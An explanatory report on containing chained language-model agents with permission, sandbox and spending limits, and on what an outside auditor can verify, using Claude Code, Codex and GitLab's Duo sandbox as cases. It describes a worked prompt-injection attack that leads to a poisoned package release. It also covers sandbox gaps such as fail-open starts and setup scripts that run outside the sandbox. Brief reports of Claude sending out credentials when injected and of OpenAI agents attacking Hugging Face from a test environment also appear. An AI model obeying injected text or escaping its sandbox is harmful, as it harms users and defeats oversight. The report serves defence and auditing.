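# Resource and permission limits on chained language-model agents, and what an outside auditor can verify about them

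## Chained agents, limits from software security, and the auditor's questions

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model uses software tools, such as a web browser, a file editor or a command line, to work on a task. Developers increasingly chain several agents together, so that one agent's output becomes another's input or instructions. Chained agents can divide up work that would be too much for one agent, but they can also pass a mistake, or an outsider's deception, from an agent that only reads web pages to one that can publish software or spend money.

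Developers can try to make agents safe by training the model to behave well. They can also limit the agents from outside the model, using methods that computer scientists developed in the 1970s to contain programs nobody fully trusts. These outside limits are especially useful to anyone who must check a company's claims, because they are part of ordinary software, which a person can read and test without access to the model.

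### The agent loop

The model only produces text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, turns that text into actions. The software around the model assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. If the model returns a tool call, the software runs the function, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop repeats until the model returns a final answer.

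In Bolin's example, the user wants an architecture diagram added to a project's README file. The model outputs a call to a tool named "shell" with the command `cat README.md`, which prints the file. The software runs the command, adds the file's text to the conversation, and sends the whole conversation to the model in the next query. A single user request can set off hundreds of such calls.

Engineers call the software around a language model the harness. Anthropic's glossary for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes Claude as the model and Claude Code as the harness, which supplies file access, command execution, permission checks and the agent loop. A model can request any action it can describe, but nothing happens until the harness acts on the request. If the harness blocks the request, the model's reasons for making it have no effect.

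### Orchestrators and sub-agents

An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task among other agents, called sub-agents. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a working system whose orchestrator, the lead agent, reads the user's question, makes a plan and creates sub-agents, typically three to five at once. The sub-agents search in parallel and report back, and the lead agent combines their findings and may create more sub-agents. The lead agent's written instructions to each sub-agent should give an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and the boundaries of the task. In early versions, the lead agent gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". With that instruction, one sub-agent studied the car-chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025.

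An orchestrator receives little information about what its sub-agents do. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a sub-agent's tool calls stay out of the main conversation, and the main agent gets only a summary at the end. An orchestrator's account of a task is therefore weak evidence of what its sub-agents did, and the harness's own records are better evidence.

Suppose a person maintains a software library, which is code that other developers build into their programs, and asks an orchestrator to update it and release the new version. The orchestrator uses three sub-agents. A research agent searches the web for changes in the components the library depends on. A coding agent edits the source code in the library's repository and runs the tests. A release agent publishes the result to a public package registry using an access token, a string of characters that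 the registry accepts as proof of permission. The token has a label, called its scope, that names the operations it permits. A bad release would do more harm than a poor research summary that wastes an afternoon, because the release reaches everyone who installs the library.

### Limits and instructions

A permission limit is a rule on which operations an agent may perform on which resources. For example, the release agent may publish this library and no other. A resource limit caps a quantity, such as calls, money, running time, number of agents, or tokens (here meaning the fragments of text by which providers meter a model's work). Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* lists both permissions and cost limits among the controls in its developer kit. A careful developer wants both, because an agent allowed to publish only one library could still publish forty versions of it in an hour, and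 a cap of one release a day doesn't restrict which library the agent releases.

Limiting each agent's tool calls does not limit the total for a task unless the number of agents is also capped. If each agent may make 20 calls, an orchestrator with *k* sub-agents has 20(*k* + 1) calls available. Early versions of Anthropic's research system created 50 sub-agents for simple queries, which under this limit would allow 1,020 calls, including the orchestrator's own. By Anthropic's figures, multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat even when they work as intended.

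Anthropic dealt with the 50 sub-agents by writing rules into the prompts. Simple fact-finding should take one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls, a direct comparison might take 2 to 4 sub-agents with 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research could use more than 10 sub-agents. These rules are instructions, which the model usually follows but may not. Anthropic explains in its documentation of Claude Code's permission rules that the harness enforces those rules, while instructions in a prompt affect what the model tries to do but not what the harness allows. If a rule denies the pattern `Bash(rm *)`, the model can still try to run the delete command `rm`, but Claude Code blocks the call.

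The same limit often exists both as an instruction in the prompt and as a restriction enforced by software. Codex puts a message in the prompt that describes its sandbox, which restricts the files and network connections a command can reach. The message helps the model avoid pointless requests. The sandbox would be just as strong without the message, but if the sandbox were switched off, the limit would depend on the model choosing to follow the message.

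In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) argue that training a model never to do something gives only a statistical guarantee, which depends on the inputs the model receives. If a guard is right 99% of the time, an attacker can look for the other 1%. Even without an attacker, if a model breaks an instruction in 1% of the requests where it applies, and the failures are independent, a chain that makes 100 such requests has a 63% chance of at least one breach. Long conversations create another risk, because Claude Code summarizes a conversation when it outgrows the model's capacity, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early on may be lost.

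Some controls share features of both limits and instructions. In Claude Code's "auto" mode, a classifier reviews most actions and blocks the ones it rates as risky. The classifier is separate from the model that requested the action, as a limit should be, but it can misjudge, so it has a failure rate, as instructions do.

### Least privilege and the reference monitor

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out eight design principles that Levchenko was still teaching in 2017 in a computer security course, *CSE 127*. One of them, least privilege, holds that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. The main reason is to limit the damage from an accident or error. Least privilege also helps auditors, because fewer programs could have misused a given privilege and so fewer need examining. For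 example, if only the release agent holds a publishing token, someone investigating a bad release can start with that agent.

The principle is harder to apply to agents than to conventional software. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs in advance. An agent's needs depend on what the user asks it to do, which the developer can't know beforehand. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a browser agent told to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing code. The agent needs to open that issue and write in its comment box, and should have access to nothing else in the user's session. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the permissions it needs change, and by then the agent has read text that strangers may have written.

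Least privilege says how much authority to grant. Something must then hold each program to its grant, and the classic account of that component comes from a study for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, called it a reference monitor. It checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what that program may do. A table can hold the list, with the parties that act in the rows and the things they act on in the columns. For the library update it might look like this:

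| | Web pages | Repository | Package registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | none | read | none |
| Research agent | read | none | none |
| Coding agent | none | read, write | none |
| Release agent | none | read | publish this library |

Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

- It must be tamper-proof. If a program can alter the mechanism, its verdicts are worthless.
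- It must always run. If it stands aside for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must themselves meet the other two requirements.
- It must be small enough for people to analyze and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case, and there is no basis for certifying the system.

He showed how a real machine, the HIS 635 mainframe of the time, failed. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read or write a file, the program called the operating system, most of which ran with the memory check suspended, so the check did not always run. Treating the operating system itself as the mechanism would not have solved the problem, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyze completely.

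The harness is the natural place for a reference monitor over agents, and the same failures recur there. A coding agent that can edit the file holding its own permission rules can tamper with its monitor. Christodorescu and colleagues examine eleven attacks on commercial agents, and they classify one that ran arbitrary commands through the coding agent Amp as a failure of tamper resistance. They attribute a data theft through Microsoft's Copilot partly to excessive privilege and partly to gaps in what the system checked.

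### The confused deputy and prompt injection

A monitor can meet all of Anderson's requirements and still allow a harmful action. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the company had given it a license to write there. The same directory held the billing records. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the debugging output file. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had the necessary license, and debugging text overwrote the bills.

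Every check worked as its designers intended. Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, the customer who invoked it and the company that licensed it. The compiler could not show which authority it was using for a given request. A program tricked into using its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it is called a confused deputy. Hardy considered having the compiler inspect file names but gave up on the idea because legitimate requests could look the same and the list of sensitive files kept growing. His remedy was the capability, an unforgeable ticket that identifies an object and authorizes its use. Customers would pass the compiler a ticket for the output file, and those with no right to the billing file would have no ticket for it.

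Language models are unusually prone to the confused-deputy problem because instructions and data reach them in the same form. Prompt injection is text in the material an agent reads that the agent wrongly treats as instructions. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) defines indirect prompt injection as involving three parties: a user with a legitimate task, an agent working for the user, and an outside source that the agent consults but that has no authority to direct it. The attacker plants text in the source and needs to do nothing more, since the agent will read it while working on the user's task.

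In the library update, the attacker might control a web page that mixes real advice on upgrading one of the components with a false claim that new releases must include a helper package, which the attacker wrote. The research agent puts this claim in its summary. The orchestrator passes the summary on as a requirement, the coding agent adds the package, and the release agent publishes the result with a valid token. The table above allows all of these actions because it limits what each agent may access but not whose words it may act on.

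*Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) traces the problem to implicit trust between agents, in which a high-privilege agent accepts a message from a compromised low-privilege agent without verifying its authority. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) treats indirect injection as a confused-deputy attack, in which the attacker initiates the action using the user's authority. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a confused deputy more narrowly, as arising only when the agent can access a resource that the authenticated user giving the command cannot, such as when an employee gets a company agent to list everyone's salary. The poisoned release does not meet that definition, because the user was entitled to publish. The wider definition is more useful for chains, because the person whose words steer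 the release agent may never have logged in to anything.

Better models may not make the problem go away. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review, reports an early benchmark of 1,054 test cases in which attacks on an agent built on GPT-4, a 2023 model, succeeded about one time in four. It finds that newer defenses, such as marking untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart, have only partly reduced the risk in the studies so far. Part of the difficulty is that agents need to take direction from what they read. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a tool's documentation also changes an agent's behavior, as it is meant to.

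The remaining question, central to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, is how much authority untrusted text can invoke. Limits can restrict what the attacker achieves, though they do not prevent the deception. If the release agent's token covers one library and the registry accepts one release a day, the attacker above gets one poisoned release of one library. If the token covered everything the user owns, the attacker could get much more.

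### What an outside auditor can ask

An outside auditor of such a system may see its configurations, logs, access tokens and test results, but does not see the model's weights (the numbers set in training), its activations (the values it computes as it runs) or the training process. In practice, some auditors get less access than this and others get more.

An auditor's lack of access to the model's internals matters little for a limit in the harness, because the model does not enforce it, but matters a lot for an instruction, which the model itself must follow. Suppose a developer relies on a prompt that forbids publishing before the tests pass, and the auditor tries 300 times to provoke a violation without success. By a standard statistical rule, this result excludes only failure rates above about 1%, with 95% confidence, and it applies only to attempts resembling those 300, while an attacker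 may try something different.

Four questions cover what the auditor needs to know about any limit:

1. **What limit is declared?** The scope on the release agent's token is one piece of evidence. It might name a single library and the operation "publish".
2. **Does it block when tested?** The auditor can submit a request to publish some other library and keep the refusal that comes back.
3. **Does it cover every route?** Evidence here would be an inventory of all the tools, credentials and network connections through which any agent in the chain could reach the registry, with the check that applies to each.
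4. **Did it hold throughout the period?** A dated record of every change to the settings, alongside the calls the harness ran and refused, would help to answer this.

To test whether a limit blocks a tool call, the auditor should send a prewritten call directly to the harness or the registry. If the auditor instead asks the agent to misbehave and the agent declines, the limit is not tested.

The auditor asks about the period because settings can change. Codex allows the sandbox configuration to be changed mid-conversation, and Bolin notes that outside tool servers can change the list of tools they offer while an agent is running. Claude Code writes each message, tool use and result to a plain text file on the user's machine. An auditor can read this file easily, but someone could just as easily edit it first, which is why there is interest in tamper-evident logs.

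A passed test shows that a limit works on the route the tester tried, but not that every other route is closed. Anderson wrote that "tiger teams", the hired attackers of his day, can reveal flaws, but if they find none, the only conclusion is that "the security state of the system is unknown." Ordinary use doesn't settle the question either. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that people doing their normal work do not try improper paths, so they never discover that one is open.

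Claude Code, a coding agent, has two ways to reach a user's files, according to guidance from the University of Vermont. Its built-in tools read and edit files inside the Claude Code process, and the command line starts separate programs that can open the same files. A control on one path does not automatically cover the other. If an auditor uses the built-in reader to test a rule against reading a password file, the rule may pass, but the test won't show whether a short script run from the command line could read the file. Codex has a similar gap by design, because its sandbox applies to its own shell tool but not to tools from outside servers, which must provide their own safeguards.

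The mediation boundary consists of the routes on which something checks an agent's requests. Anything the agent does by another route is neither limited nor recorded. An auditor has to study how the system is built to find the boundary, which is easier if the developer has put the check at a point where all the routes meet. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a browser sandbox, ceLLMate, that ignores the agent's clicks and keystrokes and applies its rules to the web requests they produce, because those requests show the agent's actions on a site in a meaningful form. In the library update, the package registry can be the point where requests are checked. If it accepts no release without a valid token, the auditor only has to list who can get one, including any agent that can read the file where the release agent's token is stored.

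## A sandbox around a coding agent: GitLab's Duo Agent Platform

The Duo Agent Platform from GitLab, a code-management site, lets customers give language-model agents coding jobs, such as writing a change or reviewing a proposed one. GitLab calls each job a flow. The agents in a flow run commands on a real machine, and GitLab confines those commands with a sandbox, as Codex does.

A developer could instead ask a person to approve each command, but people stop reading the requests. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approved about 93% of them, and that adding a sandbox cut requests by 84%. A sandbox also works when someone has fooled both the model and its user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that told it to send out login credentials, and Claude complied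 in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network traffic would have prevented this.

### How an operating system confines a process

To open a file or send data, a process (a running program) must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel can reject the request. When a confined process starts another program, the same restrictions apply to that program. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* describes how, in Claude Code, a script that the agent writes and runs is subject to the same limits as the command that started it.

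GitLab uses Anthropic's Sandbox Runtime (SRT), which Anthropic built for Claude Code and released as open source. On Linux, SRT draws on several features of the kernel:

- **A separate view of the file system.** A tool called bubblewrap puts the process in its own mount namespace, where the kernel shows it a different arrangement of files from the one other programs see. Some directories can be read-only there, and others can be missing.
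- **Restricted system calls.** A filter called seccomp makes the kernel refuse chosen system calls. SRT can use it to block Unix domain sockets, which are channels between programs on the same machine. A powerful system service may be listening at the other end of one. Anthropic lists this filter as optional in Claude Code.
- **Network traffic through a checking proxy.** The process has no direct connection to the outside. A relay carries its requests to a proxy, a program that runs outside the sandbox and forwards only requests for allowed domains.

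The proxy decides whether to allow a request based on the site's name and does not decrypt the traffic. An auditor could therefore use a record of its decisions to see which sites a run contacted, but not what it sent them.

NVIDIA's AI red team, which attacks AI systems to find weaknesses, explains in *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* why the operating system should enforce the limits. A harness can inspect a tool call before carrying it out, but once the call starts another program, the harness can neither see nor control what that program does. GitLab sandboxes the whole flow run, so a file tool and a script that run in the same job should meet the same limits, unlike in Claude Code.

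### What a flow may reach

A flow usually runs on a runner, a machine that carries out automated jobs for a GitLab project. The job starts from an image, a package of files and programs that sets up its environment. GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* gives the default rules. The flow may write to its working directory, which holds the project's code, and to `/tmp`, which holds temporary files. It may not write to the directory that holds the sandbox's settings, which stops an agent from loosening the rules it runs under.

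Reading is much less restricted. The default rules block only `~/.ssh`, where login keys are usually stored. The sandbox also withholds most environment variables, which are named values that often contain passwords. It passes on those that the platform and Git, the version-control program, need to work.

Four destinations are always open, and customers cannot remove them: the job's own machine, the machine hosting the job's container, the customer's GitLab site, and the GitLab service that coordinates flows. Every other domain is blocked unless someone adds it to an allowlist. The list accepts patterns such as `*.domain.com` but not a bare `*`, which would allow every domain.

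The owner of a customer's top-level group, the collection that contains all its projects, sets a baseline. Each project can then have a file, `agent-config.yml`, with its own additions. A checkbox in the group's settings determines how the two combine:

| In the project's file | Flexible mode | Strict mode |
|---|---|---|
| Extra allowed domains | join the group's list | have no effect |
| Extra denied domains | join the group's list | join the group's list |
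| GitLab's recommended domains | project's choice replaces the group's | project can only turn them off |
| Access to all Unix sockets | project's choice replaces the group's | project can only turn it off |

In strict mode a project can narrow what the group allows but never widen it, which security engineers call attenuation. In flexible mode the group's list is only a starting point, so an auditor also has to read every project's file.

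The list of recommended domains has about 170 entries, including code-hosting sites, package registries and cloud storage. GitLab leaves it off by default and advises customers to turn it on only when they need it. A permitted service can become a route out of the sandbox, so Anthropic now treats each allowlist entry as granting access to everything the service can do.

These rules limit a chain of agents only loosely. Suppose the library update from the previous section runs as a single flow. The coding agent has to download components from npm, a registry of JavaScript packages, so a maintainer adds `registry.npmjs.org` to the project's file. Because the sandbox surrounds the whole flow, the research agent can now reach the registry too. GitLab's *Security threats in agentic systems* shows how a flow can give its agents different tools, with one agent that only reads a proposed change and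 another that only posts the review. That separation comes entirely from the flow's tool lists, not from the sandbox. The allowlist also applies to whole sites. npm serves downloads and accepts new releases at the same address, so only the token can permit one and forbid the other.

The sandbox would not have stopped the poisoned release either, because its rules allow both of the steps involved. The coding agent adds the malicious package by editing a file in the working directory, then sends the change to GitLab. NVIDIA's guidance does not cover this problem and treats manipulated output as the user's responsibility.

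### When the sandbox does not start

SRT confines a flow only if the image contains SRT, the flow runs on a runner, and the job can create both the mount namespace and a user namespace. The user namespace lets a program create a mount namespace without administrator rights. If any condition is not met, the flow runs without a sandbox, GitLab's network settings don't apply, and the job can reach any destination that its runner can reach. The job log then contains a warning that ends with "running command directly".

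A control fails open if the action proceeds when the check cannot run, and fails closed if the action stops. GitLab chose to fail open so that flows would keep working on runners that do not support the sandbox. Claude Code also fails open by default, but its `failIfUnavailable` setting makes it fail closed.

Failing open is a problem for an auditor because an unprotected run looks normal. The settings page still shows the allowlist, the flow finishes, and the only sign of the failure is a line in a log. Suppose one runner in fifty cannot create the namespaces, and jobs land on runners at random. A single test run would pass 98% of the time, but over 30 real runs, there would be a 45% chance that at least one went unprotected.

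GitLab made the opposite choice for its tool governance rules, which let a group allow a tool, require a person's approval for it, or deny it. According to GitLab's *Agent tool governance*, an agent receives no tools if the service that looks up these rules keeps failing. But GitLab does not enforce the rules for flows on runners, and nobody approves individual actions there. The sandbox therefore matters most on runners, where it can be silently absent.

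GitLab 19.6 introduced an option called "Don't run flows when the sandbox is unavailable". When it is on, a job fails if it cannot start the sandbox. The option covers every project in the group, and a project cannot switch it off in its own configuration file. For customers who use GitLab's standard image and no setup commands, this largely solves the problem of jobs running without the sandbox.

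The option works by checking that the job contains a command named `srt`. A project that chooses its own image or runs a `setup_script`, a list of commands that prepares the job, controls which program has that name, and GitLab acknowledges that the option cannot guarantee isolation for such projects. This fails Anderson's first requirement, that a reference monitor be tamper-proof, because the confined project supplies part of the mechanism that confines it.

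The `setup_script` is also a weak point because it runs outside the sandbox, before the sandbox starts. GitLab's *Security considerations for flow execution* warns that it runs with the access tokens of whoever triggered the flow. Anyone who can change the file can therefore influence what happens under a colleague's authority, much as Hardy's customer did with the compiler. GitLab reads the file only from the project's default branch, the main version of the code, so a change has no effect until someone merges it. GitLab recommends requiring a security reviewer to approve any such merge.

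GitLab also advises putting a firewall on the runner's host, or an equivalent rule on the cluster of machines where the jobs run. The project's image cannot override that firewall, so the firewall still limits network access when SRT is missing, but it does not restrict access to files.

### A run that prints its own evidence

In a post on its website, *How to verify your GitLab Duo Agent Platform sandbox rules*, GitLab proposes that customers test the sandbox by running a flow that attempts operations from inside it and prints which ones failed. This is a denial test, because it checks whether the sandbox refuses operations.

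Reading the settings is not enough, because a configuration file would not have revealed a past bug in SRT. GitLab's security advisory *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* describes versions of SRT that did not properly restrict the network when the policy listed no allowed domains, so a customer who chose the strictest possible setting could have had an open network. Anthropic fixed the bug in version 0.0.16, and GitLab now requires at least 0.0.20 on custom images. GitLab's own settings always list some allowed domains, so its flows probably avoided the bug.

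Under the default rules, a denial test might request the customer's GitLab site and write to `/tmp`, both of which should succeed. It might then request a site on no list, write to the home directory, and try to read a file in `~/.ssh`, all of which should fail. The test needs the attempts that should succeed because a job with a broken network connection would also fail to reach the unlisted site.

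Even then, a failure may have some other cause. The unlisted site could be down, and `~/.ssh` may be empty in a fresh job. The `setup_script` runs in the same job but outside the sandbox, so a tester can use it to put a dummy key in `~/.ssh` and to request the unlisted site just before the flow begins. If the request succeeds then but fails inside the flow, and an agent's command cannot read the dummy key, the sandbox is the likely reason. The tester should rely on the output of the commands, not on the agent's summary of it.

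Of the four audit questions, the one about the declared limit is the easiest for an auditor to answer. The limit appears in both the group's settings and the project's file, and Git records changes to the file. The job log also shows the complete sandbox settings that the job writes at the start of a run, which are better evidence than the settings page because they belong to a particular run. An auditor should check these settings for an option named `enableWeakerNestedSandbox`. It lets SRT work inside some containers, but Anthropic warns that it considerably weakens the sandbox. The example settings in GitLab's documentation do not include this option.

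A well-designed denial test shows whether the limit blocks the operations the tester tried. SRT is open source, so an auditor can also read the code that determines which operations it allows. That falls short of Anderson's standard because SRT depends on the Linux kernel, which is far too large to analyze completely.

GitLab's sandbox and network limits apply to flows on runners, but not to the GitLab agents that developers use in a code editor or from the command line, or to the chat agents on GitLab's website. A sandboxed flow can also still write to GitLab itself, within the customer's top-level group, because the customer's GitLab site is always an allowed destination. The sandbox therefore does not cover every route by which agents can act on a project, and an auditor who wants to know what they can do has to list these routes separately.

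To check whether the limit held throughout the period, an auditor can search every flow's log for the warning that the sandbox did not start, and ask when the group turned on the option that makes such jobs fail. The rules have also changed between versions. An earlier design gave flows a dedicated directory for temporary files. GitLab's *Allow `/tmp` writes in the SRT sandbox for Duo Workflow* proposed opening all of `/tmp`, partly because language models tend to write there anyway. Test results from before that change apply only to the earlier rules.

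A more basic weakness of a report from inside the sandbox is that it comes from the environment being audited. If a project uses its own image, another program could print the same lines without confining anything. Ruling that out requires proof of which code the machine had loaded, which printed output cannot provide. The test also covers only its own attempts, not what other runs did or what a `setup_script` did before the sandbox started. Connection records from a firewall outside the job would be a useful check, provided that someone other than the project's maintainers controls them.

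### NVIDIA's mandatory controls and the sandbox taxonomy

NVIDIA's red team considers three controls mandatory: blocking network access except to known-good destinations, blocking writes outside the workspace, and blocking writes to configuration files wherever they are. GitLab's default allowlist meets the network control as long as the sandbox starts. GitLab comes close to meeting the write controls, but allows writes to `/tmp`. Its reason is that each job's `/tmp` disappears when the job ends, so a file planted there cannot affect later runs.

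GitLab differs most from NVIDIA in how it controls configuration files. NVIDIA wants agents blocked from changing these files even if the user would approve the change, because they often contain commands that run outside any sandbox. Grida's *Sandbox Runtime (srt)* notes that SRT has a mandatory set of denials aimed at common escapes. GitLab adds protection for the sandbox's own settings but leaves Git's configuration accessible. An agent's change to `agent-config.yml` would take effect only after a merge, so GitLab relies on a reviewer where NVIDIA wants a hard block. NVIDIA also recommends, but does not require, preventing agents from reading files outside the workspace, and GitLab's defaults are much less restrictive than that.

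The agent sandbox taxonomy, published in March 2026, offers a way to compare such designs. Its author, georgebuilds, in *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, splits sandboxing into seven layers, among them files, network, credentials and resource limits, and scores each layer's strength from 0 to 4. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, gives the levels in more detail:

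- 0: nothing enforces the limit.
- 1: the limit depends on cooperation, and the confined process can ignore it.
- 2: software enforces the limit, and the process cannot get around it from inside, but an operator could reconfigure it.
- 3: the kernel enforces the limit, and nobody can undo it once it applies.
- 4: the resource does not exist inside the sandbox at all.

georgebuilds does not list GitLab, but gives Claude Code a 3 for both files and network. When its sandbox starts, a GitLab flow uses the same runtime, so it would probably also get a 3 for files. The network score is more debatable, because the kernel blocks the direct route but the proxy that decides which requests to forward is ordinary software. The TechRadar piece gives only a 2 to the proxy-based boundary of the test environment from which OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026. If GitLab's sandbox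 fails to start, both scores fall to 0. A single number per layer cannot show that a product scores 3 on most runs and 0 on the rest, which is the most important fact about it for an audit.

Under the taxonomy, a sandbox addresses data theft only if it scores at least 2 on each of files, network and credentials. GitLab might fail on credentials, because a flow needs some of the user's credentials to work with Git, and the sandbox passes these in as environment variables. Another product, E2B, scores 1 on credentials, and its agents can read secrets from environment variables. These scores are provisional, because the taxonomy is a first version awaiting community review and its compilers inferred most scores from documentation. They also supply a probe that people can run against a real sandbox.

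Claude Code's entry for the resource-limits layer, which covers running time, memory and similar quantities, is blank. GitLab's sandbox rules also cover only paths and domains. They determine which sites a flow can contact, but don't cap how many requests it makes, how many agents take part, or how much the model's work costs.

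## Rate and spending limits on a commercial model API

A company that sells access to a model can limit how often agents query it and how much they spend, which GitLab's sandbox does not do. Each time the agent loop repeats, the harness sends a prompt to the provider's API (application programming interface, which lets one program request work from another). The provider counts these requests on its own servers and charges for them, and the agent cannot alter the count.

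OWASP, an open community of security specialists, ranks common software risks. Its *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* describes the risk that rate and spending limits address, which is that an application allows excessive and uncontrolled use of a model. In one form, "denial of wallet", an attacker triggers so many paid operations that the owner cannot afford the bill. The risk rose from tenth to sixth in the 2026 edition of the list. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an account of that edition by the security firm Citadelo, notes that agents worsen the problem because they can turn one request into many. It recommends hard spending caps, along with cutoffs for loops and for the depth of agent chains.

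### What Anthropic counts

Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes the limits on developers who use its Claude models. Rate limits set separate caps on requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute. Spending limits cap dollars per calendar month. Both apply to a customer's whole account, called an organization. Extra API keys, the secret strings that identify a customer to the provider, do not raise the limits of the organization they belong to.

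The standard limits depend on the customer's tier. In late 2026 they were as follows for one model, Claude Opus 5.5:

| Tier | Spending per month | Requests per minute | Input tokens per minute | Output tokens per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $500 | 4,000 | 2,000,000 | 400,000 |
| Build | $1,000 | 10,000 | 5,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Scale | $200,000 | 13,000 | 10,000,000 | 2,000,000 |

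New customers may start with less, and customers who negotiate their own terms have no standard monthly cap.

These rates are far too high to restrain a single chain of agents. Even the lowest tier allows 5.76 million requests a day. If output tokens cost $25 per million, a runaway chain producing 400,000 of them a minute would spend $10 a minute and reach the $500 cap in 50 minutes. The cap would stop the chain, but the rate limit would do little more than give the owner those 50 minutes to notice the problem.

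The rate limits also allow more work than the table suggests. Most models have their own limits, so a Start customer could make 25,000 requests a minute by spreading them over every listed model. Anthropic also has a separate service for large batches, where a single submission can contain 100,000 requests. Input cached from an earlier request doesn't count toward the input-token limit, which matters for agents because the loop resends the whole conversation at every step. If 80% of the input is cached, a limit of 2 million input tokens a minute allows 10 million in total. The spending cap is harder to get around in these ways because Anthropic still charges for cached input, though at a lower price.

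Customers can divide an organization into workspaces and give each one lower limits, except that the default workspace cannot have its own spending limit. OpenAI's *Rate limits* describes a similar arrangement, with limits for each organization and project but not for individual users. OpenAI also counts some requests and tokens by the day.

### The token bucket

Anthropic enforces its rate limits with a method called the token bucket. The "tokens" in the name are permits to make a call, unrelated to fragments of text or access tokens, so it is clearer to call them credits. In its simplest form the method works like this:

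1. The bucket starts with *b* credits, which is the most it can hold.
2. The server adds *r* credits per second. When the bucket is full, it adds no more.
3. Each call removes one credit.
4. If the bucket is empty, the server refuses the call.

At most *b* + *rT* calls can pass in any interval of *T* seconds. The bucket holds at most *b* credits when the interval begins, the server adds at most *rT* during it, and each call uses one credit.

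If a bucket has *b* = 20 and *r* = 1 per second, an agent that has been idle can make 20 calls at once and then one per second. Over ten minutes, it can make at most 20 + 600 = 620 calls. Ten agents that share the bucket can also make at most 620 in total, but ten agents with separate buckets can make up to 6,200. An auditor therefore needs to know which agents draw on which bucket as well as the values of *b* and *r*.

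A published rate usually gives the refill rate *r* but not the bucket size *b*. Anthropic refills capacity continuously up to the maximum limit. For a limit of 60 requests per minute, this could mean *b* = 60 and *r* = 1 per second, which would allow up to 120 calls in one minute after a quiet spell. But Anthropic warns that it might enforce this limit as one request per second, which implies a much smaller bucket. The difference hardly matters over a day, but anyone who needs a bound on calls over a few seconds would have to measure *b* by sending a burst of requests.

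To limit text rather than calls, the server removes one credit for each token. Nobody knows how long the model's answer will be when the call begins. Anthropic counts output as the model produces it. OpenAI counts in advance, using the larger of its estimate of the request's size and the maximum answer length set by the developer.

### How chains multiply calls

Suppose an orchestrator starts *k* sub-agents, each of them starts *k* more, and this continues to depth *d*. The total number of agents is

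*N* = 1 + *k* + *k*² + … + *k*^*d*.

Multiplying both sides by *k* and subtracting the original line cancels everything except *k*^(*d*+1) − 1 on the right, so for *k* greater than 1,

*N* = (*k*^(*d*+1) − 1)/(*k* − 1).

With *k* = 4 and *d* = 3, there are 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 agents. Adding another level brings the total to 341. The 85 agents can make 52,700 calls in ten minutes if each has its own bucket of the kind above, but only 620, or about seven each, if they all share one.

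Retries also multiply requests. If a developer's program tries a failed request three times, and the library it uses tries three times on each attempt, one request can become nine. OpenAI warns about these nested retries. It also counts unsuccessful requests toward the per-minute limit, so an agent that keeps resending will stay blocked.

A shared limit caps total usage but does not divide it sensibly. One sub-agent stuck in a loop can use up the capacity that the others need, and may also hold up unrelated programs in the same organization. Workspace limits help by preventing any one workspace from using all of the organization's capacity. In Anthropic's example, an organization with 40,000 input tokens a minute restricts one workspace to 30,000, which leaves at least 10,000 for the rest.

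### Splitting a budget

Budget splitting gives each agent a share of a fixed total. When an agent starts sub-agents, their budgets plus the agent's own spending must not exceed its budget. This is attenuation applied to a quantity. An agent and all its descendants together therefore stay within that agent's budget, so the whole tree can't spend more than the orchestrator's budget, however many agents it contains.

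In the library update, the orchestrator might have $10, keep $2 for itself, and give $3 to the research agent, $4 to the coding agent and $1 to the release agent. The research agent could start 20 helpers, but they would have to share its $3. If every call costs at least 5 cents, all the agents together can make at most 200 calls.

The harness has to track this spending, because telling an orchestrator to stay within $10 does not enforce the limit. At Anthropic, workspace limits can add up to more than the organization's limit, so they do not reserve part of the budget for each workspace. The organization's limit still caps the total, but some workspaces can use it up before others have reached their own limits.

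Parallel calls can also exceed a budget if each checks the balance before the others are charged. Suppose $1 remains and ten sub-agents each make a call costing 40 cents. If all ten check the balance before any call is charged, every call goes through and together they cost $4. With *n* parallel calls costing up to *c* each, the overshoot can be almost *nc*.

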